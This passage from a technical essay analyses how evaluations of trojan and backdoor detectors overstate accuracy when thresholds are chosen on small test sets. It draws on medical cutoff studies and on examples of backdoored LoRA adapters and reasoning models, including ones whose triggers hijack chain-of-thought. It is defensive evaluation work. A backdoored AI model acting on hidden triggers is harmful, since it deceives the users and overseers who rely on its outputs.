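The argument for a useful detector is short. Let *J*(*t*) be the true index at threshold *t*, meaning its value in the whole population, and let *t*\* be the threshold where *J* is highest. At any threshold fixed in advance, the index measured on a sample is an unbiased estimate of the true one. The best index in the sample is at least as high as the sample's index at *t*\*, so on average it is at least *J*(*t*\*). But the true index at the chosen threshold cannot be higher than *J*(*t*\*), because no threshold is better than *t*\*. Together these give

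average reported index ≥ *J*(*t*\*) ≥ average true index at the chosen threshold.

The difference between the two ends is the *optimism*, the amount by which performance looks better on the networks used to choose the threshold than on new ones. It has two parts. The researcher reports better performance than even the best threshold could achieve on new networks, and the threshold she chose will probably perform worse than the best one. The useless detector shows only the first part, since all its thresholds are equally bad.

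Wang and colleagues had 18 trojaned and 18 clean networks in each setting, and they gave every method the threshold that made it most accurate on those same networks. By the formula, a useless method would average 59% accuracy in such a test, so 59% is a better baseline for their results than 50%. The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair either, even though all their thresholds were chosen the same way. Choosing thresholds like this adds nine percentage points on average to a useless method's accuracy and nothing to a perfect one's, so a weak method can look closer to a strong one than it is.

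### The best threshold for the twelve networks

For Detector 1, the running count is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. It peaks at 4 just after the threshold passes the trojaned network at 0.41. Any threshold from 0.34 up to, but not including, 0.41 therefore gives the highest index, 4/6, and the highest accuracy, 10/12 (83%).

With six networks of each kind, a useless detector has an average accuracy of 64% at its best threshold, so 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance that a useless detector would do at least this well is C(12,10)/C(12,6) = 66/924, or 7%. The rank test, which uses the order of all the scores, gave a one-sided *p*-value of 2% for the same networks. In this case, the best accuracy gives weaker evidence that the detector works at all than the area does.

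The location of the threshold is even less certain than the accuracy. Suppose the trojaned network at 0.41 had scored 0.30 instead. Four separate ranges of thresholds would then tie for the highest accuracy, 9/12:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.70 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 0.34 to 0.55 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.26 to 0.30 | 5/6 | 2/6 |
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 1 | 3/6 |

After one score changes, the researcher must choose between two thresholds with equal accuracy, one that flags no clean networks and one that flags half of them. The same change lowers the area under the ROC curve only from 31/36 to 30/36.

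### Depression questionnaires

Medical researchers have measured the effect on real data by drawing many small samples from a large pool of patients. Doctors use the PHQ-9 questionnaire to screen for depression, and a patient whose score reaches a cutoff gets a fuller assessment. The standard cutoff is 10. Many small studies look for a better cutoff in their own data, then report the questionnaire's accuracy at that cutoff.

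Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 such studies, with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression. They treated this pool as the whole population. Its best cutoff by Youden's index was 8, with a sensitivity (TPR) of 80.4% and a specificity (1 − FPR) of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, chose the best cutoff in each sample, and compared the sample's accuracy at that cutoff with the population's accuracy at 8. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. The last column shows the results of using the cutoff of 8 in every sample.

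| Participants | Sensitivity, best cutoff in sample | Specificity, best cutoff in sample | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The samples in the last column are just as small, but the bias almost disappears. Small samples make an estimate noisy, and searching for the best cutoff turns that noise into bias.

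The chosen cutoffs also varied, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 participants, and only 17% of those samples gave the correct value of 8. With 1,000 participants the cutoffs still ranged from 5 to 11, and a third of samples gave 8. Levis and colleagues point out that researchers often explain such differences by saying that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. In this experiment every sample came from the same population, so chance alone produced the spread. Chance could also explain why two network architectures seem to need different thresholds when only ten networks of each are tested.

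These differences understate the optimism defined above. They include only its first part, because they are measured against the best cutoff in the population. A clinic that adopted a cutoff of 14 from a small study would also lose accuracy because 14 is a poor cutoff.

### Why sensitivity took almost all the bias

About one participant in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 had about ten people with it and ninety without. One person changes the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points but the specificity by only about one. At a fixed cutoff of 8, the standard error in such a sample is about 13 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. Youden's index weights the two rates equally, so maximizing it mostly selects cutoffs where the measured sensitivity is high by chance.

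Levis and colleagues also suggest that the shape of the score distributions lets a search for a threshold gain a lot of sensitivity while losing little specificity. People with depression had roughly normally distributed scores centred on 13, while most of the others had low scores, with a median of 3 and a long tail above it.

The specificity in a single study can be inaccurate even when the average bias is near zero. In samples whose best cutoff was 5 or lower, the specificity was 16 to 17 points below the population's value at a cutoff of 8. In samples whose best cutoff was 11 or higher, it was 9 to 11 points above. These errors largely cancelled out over 1,000 samples, but a researcher with only one sample can't average them out.

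For trojan detectors, choosing the threshold on the test networks should mostly bias the rate measured on fewer networks. If a test has five trojaned networks and fifty clean ones, the measured TPR will probably be too high. If clean networks are scarcer, the measured FPR will probably be too low. With equal numbers, both rates should look better than they are.

### What can reduce the optimism

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier simulation with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. The true sensitivity and specificity at the best cutoff were both 84%. Choosing the cutoff from the data typically gave about 90% for both with 40 patients in total, and 86% with 200. Under the normal model with equal spread, a true accuracy of 84% corresponds to an area of 0.92, so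 one could expect about the same bias as in the 40-patient case for a good trojan detector tested on 20 networks of each kind. Its error rate would appear to be about 10%, when the true rate, even at the best threshold, is 16%.

They also looked for the effect in five systematic reviews, which included both studies that fixed the cutoff beforehand and studies that chose it from their data. Accuracy was higher in the second group, by about as much as if both rates had risen from 84% to 87%. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, but the difference is in the direction that the simulation predicts.

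The same simulations tried three remedies on samples of 40:

- *Assume a shape for the scores.* The researcher fits a normal distribution to each class and calculates the best cutoff and both rates from the fitted curves. When the scores really were normal, this reduced the estimates to 85%, one point too high. When they were skewed, it underestimated sensitivity by 2 to 13 points and overestimated specificity by 7 or 8. A more flexible family of curves, the gamma distributions, did better.
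- *Smooth the ROC curve.* The researcher draws a smooth curve through the staircase and takes the best point on that. The typical error was at most 4 points in either direction.
- *Leave one case out.* She sets the cutoff without one patient, classifies that patient, and repeats this for everyone. This form of cross-validation also removed much of the bias, though it sometimes made specificity look too low.

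All three change the reported accuracy much more than they improve the threshold. A researcher with twelve networks who smooths her curve may report a more realistic accuracy, but she still has little idea where the best threshold is. Leeflang and colleagues conclude that finding a reliable threshold requires a large sample, and suggest at least 100 cases of each kind as a rule of thumb. For smaller studies, they recommend showing all the individual results and the ROC curve without singling out the best point on it. Most tests of whole-network detectors use far fewer than 100 networks of each kind, so this advice applies to them.

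### Thresholds set from clean networks alone

A researcher can set the threshold using only the clean networks, for example at their highest score, rather than search for the threshold with the best accuracy. For Detector 1, the highest clean score is 0.62, and three of the six trojaned networks score above it. The resulting TPR of 50% is an unbiased estimate for that threshold because the trojaned scores were not used to choose it, but it is still a rough estimate with only six networks.

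The measured FPR of zero, however, is uninformative, because the way she chose the threshold guaranteed that none of the six clean networks would score above it. She needs to know how often a new clean network will score above the threshold.

When the threshold is the highest score among *n* clean networks, a new clean network exceeds it with probability 1/(*n* + 1) on average, whatever the distribution of the scores. This is because each of the *n* + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest score, provided they all come from the same population and no scores tie. For six clean networks, the probability is 1/7, or about 14%.

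This is an average over many researchers who each draw their own *n* clean networks, and some of them will be unlucky. If all the clean networks that one of them draws happen to have low scores, her threshold will be too low and her true FPR much higher than 1/(*n* + 1). Her true FPR exceeds some value *q* only if none of her *n* networks belongs to the top share *q* of the clean population. For independent networks, the chance of that is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper bound on the FPR:

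*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean networks | Average FPR on new clean networks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 59 | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

If a researcher tests her detector on four clean networks and it flags none of them, she still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it will flag half of all clean networks. To lower that upper bound to 1%, she needs 299 clean networks with none flagged. For all but the smallest samples, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean networks tested.

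The same bound applies when someone fixes a threshold in advance and then finds no false alarms among *n* clean networks. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models in the test described earlier. If those models were independent draws from the population of interest, the true FPR could be as high as 21%.

Using a lower threshold catches more trojans but raises the FPR by a predictable amount. If the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* clean scores, the FPR on new clean networks averages *k*/(*n* + 1). With ten clean networks and the second-highest score as the threshold, the average is 18% and the upper bound is 39%.

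A researcher can also set a threshold above every clean score she has seen by assuming that clean scores are normally distributed. The six clean scores have a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If these were the exact population values, a threshold of 0.60 would give an FPR of 5%. But they are estimates from six networks, and using Student's *t* distribution to account for this raises the threshold to 0.71. At that threshold, the detector catches only two of the six trojaned networks. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold would be 1.00, and the detector would catch none. These figures also depend on the far tail of the normal curve, and six networks are too few to check whether the tail has that shape. The highest-score rule doesn't need this assumption, but its average FPR can't be below 1/(*n* + 1).

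These calculations assume that new clean networks come from the same population as the old ones. A researcher usually trains her own clean networks with one recipe and perhaps one base model, while the networks she wants to screen come from strangers who used other data and settings. Badly trained clean networks often caused false alarms in TrojAI, and they could exceed a threshold set by ten well-trained ones far more often than one time in eleven. Training another 289 networks with the same recipe would not reveal the problem.

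## Why a high area may not give a usable threshold

A detector can rank trojaned networks above clean ones in every group that a researcher tests, yet have no single threshold that works for all the groups. The groups might be different architectures, base models or training recipes. Here is an invented example with two groups of four networks:

| | Clean scores | Trojaned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
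| Group 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 |

The area is 1 in each group. A threshold of 0.25 separates group 1 perfectly but flags every network in group 2. A threshold of 0.65 separates group 2 perfectly but flags nothing in group 1. No threshold classifies more than six of the eight networks correctly.

If the researcher pools the groups, the four trojaned and four clean networks make 16 trojaned-clean pairs. The trojaned networks at 0.7 and 0.8 outscore all four clean ones, but those at 0.3 and 0.4 outscore only two each. The trojaned network therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the pooled area is 0.75.

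### Pairs within groups and between groups

All the mistakes come from one combination of groups:

| | Clean, group 1 | Clean, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, group 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Trojaned, group 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The pooled area is always a weighted average of the areas in such a table. Let *s*(*g*) be the share of trojaned networks that belong to group *g*, and *r*(*h*) the share of clean networks that belong to group *h*. Let *A*(*g*, *h*) be the chance that a trojaned network from *g* outscores a clean one from *h*. Then

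pooled area = the sum of *s*(*g*) × *r*(*h*) × *A*(*g*, *h*) over all *g* and *h*.

In the example every weight is ¼, which gives ¼ × (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The formula comes from *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019). *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) expresses it in counts of pairs.

The pooled area depends less on performance within groups as the number of groups grows. With *K* groups of equal size and the same class mix, 1 pair in *K* comes from within a group. If the scores separate the classes perfectly within every group but the groups' score ranges don't overlap, the pooled area is ½ + 1/(2*K*), or 0.55 for ten groups.

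The pooled area can also overstate how well the detector works within each group. Suppose every network in group 2 scores higher than every network in group 1, and the detector does no better than chance within each group. If 90% of the trojaned networks come from group 2 and 90% of the clean ones from group 1, the pooled area is 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90. The pooled area depends on whether trojans are more common in some groups than in others, even though it doesn't depend on their overall prevalence.

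Kallus and Zhou used real data on criminal defendants to train a model to score people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent crime. The area was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, so the model seemed to rank both groups about equally well. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who committed a violent crime in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

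If the pooled area is 1, some common threshold separates all the tested networks, but a researcher who has seen only one group may not find it. For example, if the trojaned networks in group 1 had scored 0.7 and 0.8, any threshold from 0.6 up to 0.7 would separate both groups. Someone who had only group 1 might choose 0.3, and would then flag every clean network in group 2.

### A threshold that failed at other ranks

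A real example comes from the preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, in which Lelle (2026) tested whether statistics of a LoRA adapter's weights reveal a trojan without running the model. A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing language model behaves, so each adapter and its base model together form one network.

Each adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B changes 196 weight matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix, and other properties, such as how concentrated the change is in a few directions. Summarising these measurements over the matrices gave 19 candidate statistics. The standard deviation of the 196 sizes had an area of 1.000 on 4 clean and 30 trojaned adapters. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score.

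Those adapters all had *rank* 16. The rank controls how many numbers an adapter stores for each matrix, and people who train adapters choose it freely. Lelle repeated the test at ranks 8 and 32, and on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the scores in millionths, and its last column counts the adapters that score above the original threshold of 105.2.

| Model and rank | Clean scores | Trojaned scores | Area | Flagged at 105.2 |
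|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 102.4 to 105.2 | 106.2 to 111.9 | 1.000 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 trojaned |
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 77.5 to 81.3 | 82.9 to 85.5 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 trojaned |
| 1.5B, rank 32 | 125.5 to 128.1 | 130.4 to 134.3 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 trojaned |
| 7B, rank 16 | 57.8 to 63.2 | 57.3 to 64.2 | 0.645 | 0 of 4 clean, 0 of 19 trojaned |

The three ranks of the smaller model behave like the groups in the invented example. A higher rank raises the scores of clean and trojaned adapters together. This leaves the area at each rank unchanged but makes a threshold set at a lower rank useless. Pooling the three ranks gives 36 trojaned and 10 clean adapters. Of their 360 pairs, 249 are in the right order, so the pooled area is only 0.69.

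The problem on the larger model is instead that clean and trojaned scores overlap almost completely, and because 11 of the 19 trojaned adapters score below the highest clean one, no threshold separates the two groups. The best of the 19 statistics on this model had an area of 0.697, and with a threshold just high enough to flag none of the four clean adapters, it caught only nine of the 19 trojaned ones.

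### Sampling error or a different population?

A threshold can fail on new networks because the first sample was small or because the new networks come from a different population. Training more networks of the original kind reduces only the first problem.

The area of 1.000 on the first 34 adapters is unlikely to be due to chance. A useless statistic would rank the four clean adapters below all the others with probability 1 in C(34,4) = 46,376. With 19 statistics and two possible directions, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is at most 38/46,376, or 0.08%. This assumes that the adapters are independent, which is doubtful because the 30 trojaned ones share three random seeds. However, the statistic and its direction were already fixed when Lelle tested ranks 8 and 32. A useless statistic would separate three adapters from three others with probability 1 in 20, and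 at both ranks with probability about 1 in 400.

Even with perfect separation, both the area and the threshold remain very uncertain. Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1 for the area. The threshold was set from only four clean adapters, so its FPR on new clean adapters of the same kind averages 20% and could be as high as 53%. The reported gap between the classes is 1.0 and the clean scores span 2.8, so a fifth clean adapter could easily score above the threshold. These figures don't support Lelle's description of the gap as about ten times the spread of the clean scores.

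The failure at rank 32 is almost certainly not sampling error. If all seven clean adapters came from one population, all three at rank 32 would outscore all four at rank 16 with probability only 1/35. The lowest clean score at rank 32 is also 20.3 above the highest at rank 16, a gap about seven times the range of clean scores at rank 16.

The areas alone don't show whether the statistic works less well on the 7B model. Newcombe's interval for the 7B model's area of 0.645 runs from 0.35 to 0.86, which overlaps the interval for the smaller model. The statistic was also the best of 19 on the smaller model, so some decline was to be expected.

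The scores themselves give a better explanation. On the smaller model, trojaned adapters scored 4.6 higher than clean ones on average, and the clean scores had a standard deviation of 1.1. On the larger model, the difference was 0.53 and the clean scores had a standard deviation of 2.1. If clean and trojaned scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply an area above 0.99 for the smaller model and about 0.57 for the larger one.

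Most of the variation on the larger model came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's initial weights and the order of its training data. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 57.3 and 60.0, and those with seed 2 between 61.4 and 63.8, whether or not they had a trojan. Comparing only adapters with the same seed doesn't reliably help, because under seed 1 at least three of the five trojaned adapters scored below the clean one.

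Some trojans on the 7B model barely worked, which might make the statistic look worse than it is. But three adapters whose triggers worked at least 92% of the time averaged 61.3, the same as the clean adapters. This suggests a real change between the two models, although there were only four clean adapters on each.

### Six adapters on a Llama model

Lelle also tested the weight statistics on Llama 3.2 1B, with three clean and three trojaned adapters. The statistic that had separated the Qwen adapters ranked only five of the nine pairs correctly, an area of 0.556. With so few adapters, Newcombe's interval runs from 0.18 to 0.87. The statistic may not work on Llama, or it may still work fairly well and the sample was unlucky.

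Four other statistics reached an area of 1.000 on the same six adapters, which is weak evidence by itself. If all 19 candidates were useless and independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would separate the classes in the expected direction. The agreement among the four adds little because they are closely related. Three are averages of the sizes of the weight changes, and the fourth compares the sizes of the two matrices that make up each change.

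Earlier tests gave some evidence for the average size over all matrices, which had an area of 0.983 on the first Qwen adapters and 1.000 at ranks 8 and 32. It would be a reasonable statistic to name in advance for a larger Llama test. The threshold from this Llama test isn't ready for use, because a threshold set at the highest of three clean scores has an average false positive rate of 25%, with a 95% upper bound of 63%. Lelle also cautions that an area of 1.000 from three adapters against three is a weak guarantee.

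### A threshold that carried over

Lelle's second detector runs the model. It places each phrase from a list in front of 60 test inputs and measures how often the phrase produces the answer an attacker would want. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate over all phrases. Four clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model gave a threshold of 0.025, which Lelle then applied unchanged to two other base models:

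| Base model | Clean score | Trojaned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.016 | 0.382 to 0.847 (six adapters) |
| Llama 1B | 0.012 | 0.168 to 0.603 (three adapters) |

The threshold classified all eleven adapters correctly. A plausible reason is that a clean model of any size should score close to zero, because an irrelevant phrase should have little effect on it. The size of a weight change has no comparable reference point, since it depends on the rank and the base model even when there is no trojan.

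This is good evidence that the detector catches trojans on other base models, at least for the trigger in this test. It provides very little evidence about the false positive rate, because each new base model had only one clean adapter. If that adapter scores below the threshold, the upper bound on the false positive rate is still 95%, at 95% confidence.

A later test on the original model used a longer list of phrases and produced a false alarm, with a clean adapter scoring 0.031. This score is two changed answers out of 60, or 0.033, minus a small average rate. A longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to reach a high maximum, so changing the list can require a new threshold even when the base model stays the same.

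A threshold of 0.10 would have avoided this false alarm and still caught every trojaned adapter in the table. But on the original 34 adapters it would have cut the TPR from 100% to about 80%.

The later test also used a different trigger. When Lelle left out every phrase that resembled that trigger, the three trojaned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029. The threshold had carried over to new base models, but no threshold could separate these four adapters.

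### An earlier example from poisoned training data

Researchers found a similar problem in detectors that look for poisoned examples in a training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, compared their own method with several others, including the older Activation Clustering. Activation Clustering splits the training images of one class into two clusters, using the network's internal representation of each image. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the method labels the images in the smaller cluster as poisoned.

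Guo and colleagues chose a threshold to give an FPR of about 5% on clean validation images and used it throughout. These are their average results for Activation Clustering against one attack on handwritten digits:

| Poisoned share of the class | Area | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% | 0% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79% | 0% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99% | 0% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

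Between the third and fourth rows, the area hardly changes but the TPR falls from 99% to zero. At a poisoned share of 35.9%, the clusters still separate poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster is too large to be flagged. A higher size limit would catch it but would also cause more false alarms, because splitting an entirely clean class tends to produce two clusters of similar size. At 55%, the clean images form the smaller cluster, and the ranking reverses.

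This failure doesn't affect every detector. The method Guo and colleagues proposed kept an FPR of about 5% at every poisoned share in the same test, with its threshold set the same way. For Activation Clustering, they reported only areas on their other tasks because they could not find a threshold that worked in all cases. A reader who saw only Activation Clustering's average area of 0.90 on traffic signs would not know about the problem. TrojAI lost a similar warning when it switched to the area, since cross-entropy had penalised scores on the wrong scale.

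### Standardising the scores

The simplest remedy is to standardise each score within its group by subtracting the mean of the group's clean scores and dividing by their standard deviation. In both groups of the invented example, the clean scores become −0.7 and 0.7, and the trojaned scores become 2.1 and 3.5. The pooled area rises from 0.75 to 1, and one threshold separates the clean networks from the trojaned ones across all eight.

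Standardising can't improve the ranking inside a group, because it applies the same increasing function to every score there. It could help with Lelle's three ranks, where the area is already 1, but the area on the 7B model would stay at 0.645. Lelle suggests measuring adapters on that model against a baseline from several clean ones. This could change the area only if the comparison came before the results from the 196 matrices were combined, for example by comparing each matrix with its clean counterpart. Lelle has not tested this.

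The group's mean and standard deviation are also uncertain when they come from a few clean networks. If clean scores are normally distributed, correcting for this with Student's *t* distribution for four clean networks raises the threshold for an average FPR of 5% from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. For Lelle's first set of adapters, the corrected threshold is above 107, so the detector would miss at least the trojaned adapter that scored 106.2.

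### Clean reference networks

Standardising requires clean networks from the same group as the suspect one. A defender who downloads an adapter can read its rank from the accompanying settings file and train clean adapters of that rank on the same base model. This takes much less compute than training whole networks, but one or two clean adapters are not enough to standardise with.

Suppose a defender trains one clean adapter at rank 8 as a reference and divides every other adapter's score by the reference score. If her reference has the lowest clean score in Lelle's test, 77.5, another clean adapter at 81.3 will score 4.9% above it. If her reference has the highest clean score, 81.3, the trojaned adapter at 82.9 will score only 2.0% above it. A limit of 3% would therefore produce a false alarm with the first reference and miss a trojan with the second, even though the area under the curve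 at this rank is 1.

The defender also has to know which differences between networks matter. The settings file lists the rank, but it may not include the training data, the length of training or the random seed, and on the 7B model the seed mattered more than the trojan. If the training data is poisoned, the attacker chooses what share to poison, and the defender doesn't know that share. The defender can't choose the right threshold for a network without knowing which group it belongs to.

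### Recalibrating for each group

When the groups are known, a researcher can set a separate threshold for each one. Lelle recommends this for different ranks, and the clean scores suggest thresholds of 81.3 at rank 8 and 128.1 at rank 32. Lelle shows that these thresholds produce no false alarms, but only on the same three clean adapters they came from, so they need testing on new adapters.

Another option is to model how the scores differ between groups, so that each group needs fewer networks of its own. A *covariate* is a characteristic that may shift the scores, such as a patient's age or an adapter's rank. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* covers how covariates affect the choice of cutoff in medical testing.

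Lelle's data allow a rough check of this idea. Rank 16 is one doubling above 8 and one below 32, so a simple guess for its threshold is halfway between the thresholds for those two ranks, at 104.7. This is only about half a percent below the 105.2 that Lelle found. It would catch all 30 trojaned adapters at rank 16, but it would also flag at least one of the four clean ones, because the gap between the classes is so narrow.

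Setting a separate threshold for each group of networks requires many clean networks when several characteristics matter at once. For example, three base models, three ranks and two training lengths make 18 groups. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5% takes 59 clean networks with no false alarms, so doing this separately for every group would take 1,062.

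## Splitting the networks to set a threshold, and when to report the area instead

A researcher can avoid an optimistic estimate of performance by choosing the threshold on some of the networks and measuring performance on the rest. This works well with a large pool, but with twelve networks the result depends heavily on how they are split.

Here is one way to divide Detector 1's twelve scores, with three networks of each kind in each half:

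| | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | 0.05, 0.18, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.70, 0.91 |
| Half B | 0.11, 0.26, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.55, 0.83 |

The two classes don't overlap in half A, so the researcher might set the threshold midway between 0.34 and 0.41, at 0.375. On half B, this threshold misses the trojaned network that scored 0.22 and flags the clean one that scored 0.62, but classifies the other four networks correctly.

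If she calibrates on half B instead, three thresholds tie for the highest Youden's index, 1/3:

| Threshold | TPR on half B | FPR on half B | Correct on half A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.405 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.165 | 1 | 2/3 | 4 of 6 |

She will report an accuracy of 67% or 100%, depending on how she breaks the tie. Even the 100% is partly luck, because any threshold from 0.26 up to 0.55 does equally well on half B, and the midpoint, 0.405, happens to fall just below the trojaned network at 0.41 in half A. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed that network.

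The area also varies between halves this small. It is 1 in half A and 6/9 in half B. But calculating Detector 1's area requires no calibration networks, so she can use all twelve.

### What the split costs

Suppose a detector has a true area of 0.9, its scores follow the normal model with equal spread, and the researcher has ten networks of each kind. The best threshold then has an accuracy of 82%. The table compares the possible measures by how far the expected result lies above chance, in units of the standard error for a useless detector. For accuracy, it assumes that the useless detector flags half of all networks.

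| Measure | Expected result | Standard error if useless | Standard errors above chance | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, all 20 networks | 0.90 | 0.132 | 3.0 | about 95% |
| Accuracy at a known best threshold, all 20 | 82% | 11.2 points | 2.8 | 86% |
| Accuracy at the same threshold, ten held-out networks | 82% | 15.8 points | 2.0 | 43% |

The last column uses a two-sided test at the 5% level. Replacing the ranking with a single threshold loses little if the researcher already knows the best threshold. Most of the loss comes from setting ten networks aside for calibration, because halving the number of test networks raises the standard error by a factor of √2. The coarseness of a score out of ten adds to the loss. Eight correct gives a *p*-value of 0.11, so she needs at least nine for a significant result.

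She would need about 23 test networks for accuracy to be 3.0 standard errors above chance. Calibration would take the same number, for a total of about 45 networks instead of 20.

These figures still make the split look better than it is, because they assume that calibration finds the best threshold. If she sets the threshold halfway between the mean scores of five clean and five trojaned networks, she loses about one percentage point of accuracy on average. She will usually lose more if she maximises Youden's index, because that threshold depends on the few scores where the classes overlap. Calibrating on three networks of each kind and testing on the other fourteen would raise the figure from 2.0 to 2.4, but the threshold would be less reliable.

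Users need to know how often a verdict is right, and the area doesn't measure that. But ten held-out networks give only a very rough estimate of it. If the detector classifies eight of the ten correctly, the exact 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 97%. Estimating an accuracy of 82% to within five points either way takes about 230 test networks.

### Averaging over many splits

There are 400 ways to choose three clean and three trojaned networks from the twelve for calibration. If the researcher tries them all, each time using the threshold with the highest accuracy on the calibration half and averaging over any ties, the accuracy on the other half ranges from 50% to 100%, with a mean of 66%. When all twelve networks were used both to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy, the accuracy appeared to be 83%.

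She leaves out one network at a time, as Leeflang and colleagues did with patients, and uses Youden's index to choose a threshold from the other eleven. This classifies eight of the twelve correctly, or 67%. She gets the networks at 0.22 and 0.62 wrong, as before, and also the two closest to the old threshold. Without the clean network at 0.34, the midpoint of the gap moves down to 0.335, so she flags that network. Without the trojaned one at 0.41, the midpoint moves up to 0.445, so she misses it.

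Both methods remove the arbitrary choice of one split, and both give a lower, more realistic figure than 83%. The first of their two limitations is that each split has its own threshold, so the average measures how well the procedure for choosing thresholds performs. The threshold she gives a user, chosen on all twelve networks, may perform better or worse than that average.

The other limitation is that the 400 splits reuse the same twelve networks, so the spread of results between splits is not a standard error, and dividing it by √400 would not give one. Averaging over the splits removes the effect of how the networks were divided, but the result still depends on which twelve networks were trained.

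### Calibration when test data are cheap

Two studies from 2026 show how calibration works with far more data. Both test detectors that examine single inputs, for which one more clean example takes seconds of computing.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies trojaned models that write out their reasoning about a picture. A trigger in the picture steers the reasoning towards a wrong answer. The detector scores each written chain of reasoning, called a trace, and flags those that score above the 95th percentile of 50 clean traces. Generating one trace took about five seconds on average, so 50 take about four minutes. Setting a threshold this way for a detector of whole networks would mean training 50 clean networks.

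They also tried calibration sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 clean traces, keeping the same 100 test questions in each split. The TPR stayed high with a few dozen traces but did not rise steadily with the size of the set. This is expected when the threshold depends on the few highest clean scores.

Setting a threshold made the results less certain even with this much data. In one setting with 200 questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a TPR of 99.2%, with a 95% interval from 69.7% to 100%, and an area of 0.994, with an interval from 0.984 to 1. They recalibrated the threshold in every bootstrap sample, so the interval for the TPR includes the uncertainty about where the threshold should be, which doesn't affect the area.

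The other study, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), examines language models that generate text by filling in masked words, several at a time. The researchers had 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs in each setting, and they calculated the area from all 200. To measure accuracy, they calibrated on 50 of the clean inputs and tested on the other 50 and 50 triggered ones. They averaged the accuracy over 30 random splits.

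The threshold was the third-highest of the 50 clean scores, for a target FPR of 5%. The measured FPR was above the target on all eight sets of results from models without a trojan, ranging from 5.2% to 7.6% with an average of 6.3%. This isn't surprising, because a new clean input exceeds the third-highest of 50 clean scores with an average probability of 3/51, or 5.9%. With a single calibration, the true FPR could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

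By the same calculation, the threshold rule alone explains why the accuracy in one setting of their main results was only 97% even though the area was 1.000 to three decimal places. If the detector catches every triggered input and flags 5.9% of clean ones, its accuracy on equal numbers of each is (100 + 94.1)/2 ≈ 97%.

Ten clean networks are too few to target an FPR of 5% in this way. Even setting the threshold at the highest clean score gives an average FPR of 9%. Repeating the split doesn't help, because the possible thresholds still come from the same ten scores.

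### Clean-only thresholds and thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher with ten networks of each kind can obtain a threshold without using up half of them. The table compares three options.

| Source of the threshold | Trojaned networks left to measure TPR | Clean networks left to measure FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the networks | 5 | 5 |
| Highest clean score | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed in advance | 10 | 10 |

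Setting the threshold at the highest clean score keeps all ten trojaned networks for measuring the TPR. No clean networks are left to measure the FPR, so its average and upper bound come only from the number of clean networks. The threshold is also strict, which lowers the TPR. In the normal model with an area of 0.9, the TPR at the highest of ten clean scores averages 60%, compared with 82% at the threshold with the best accuracy. This method suits a user who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

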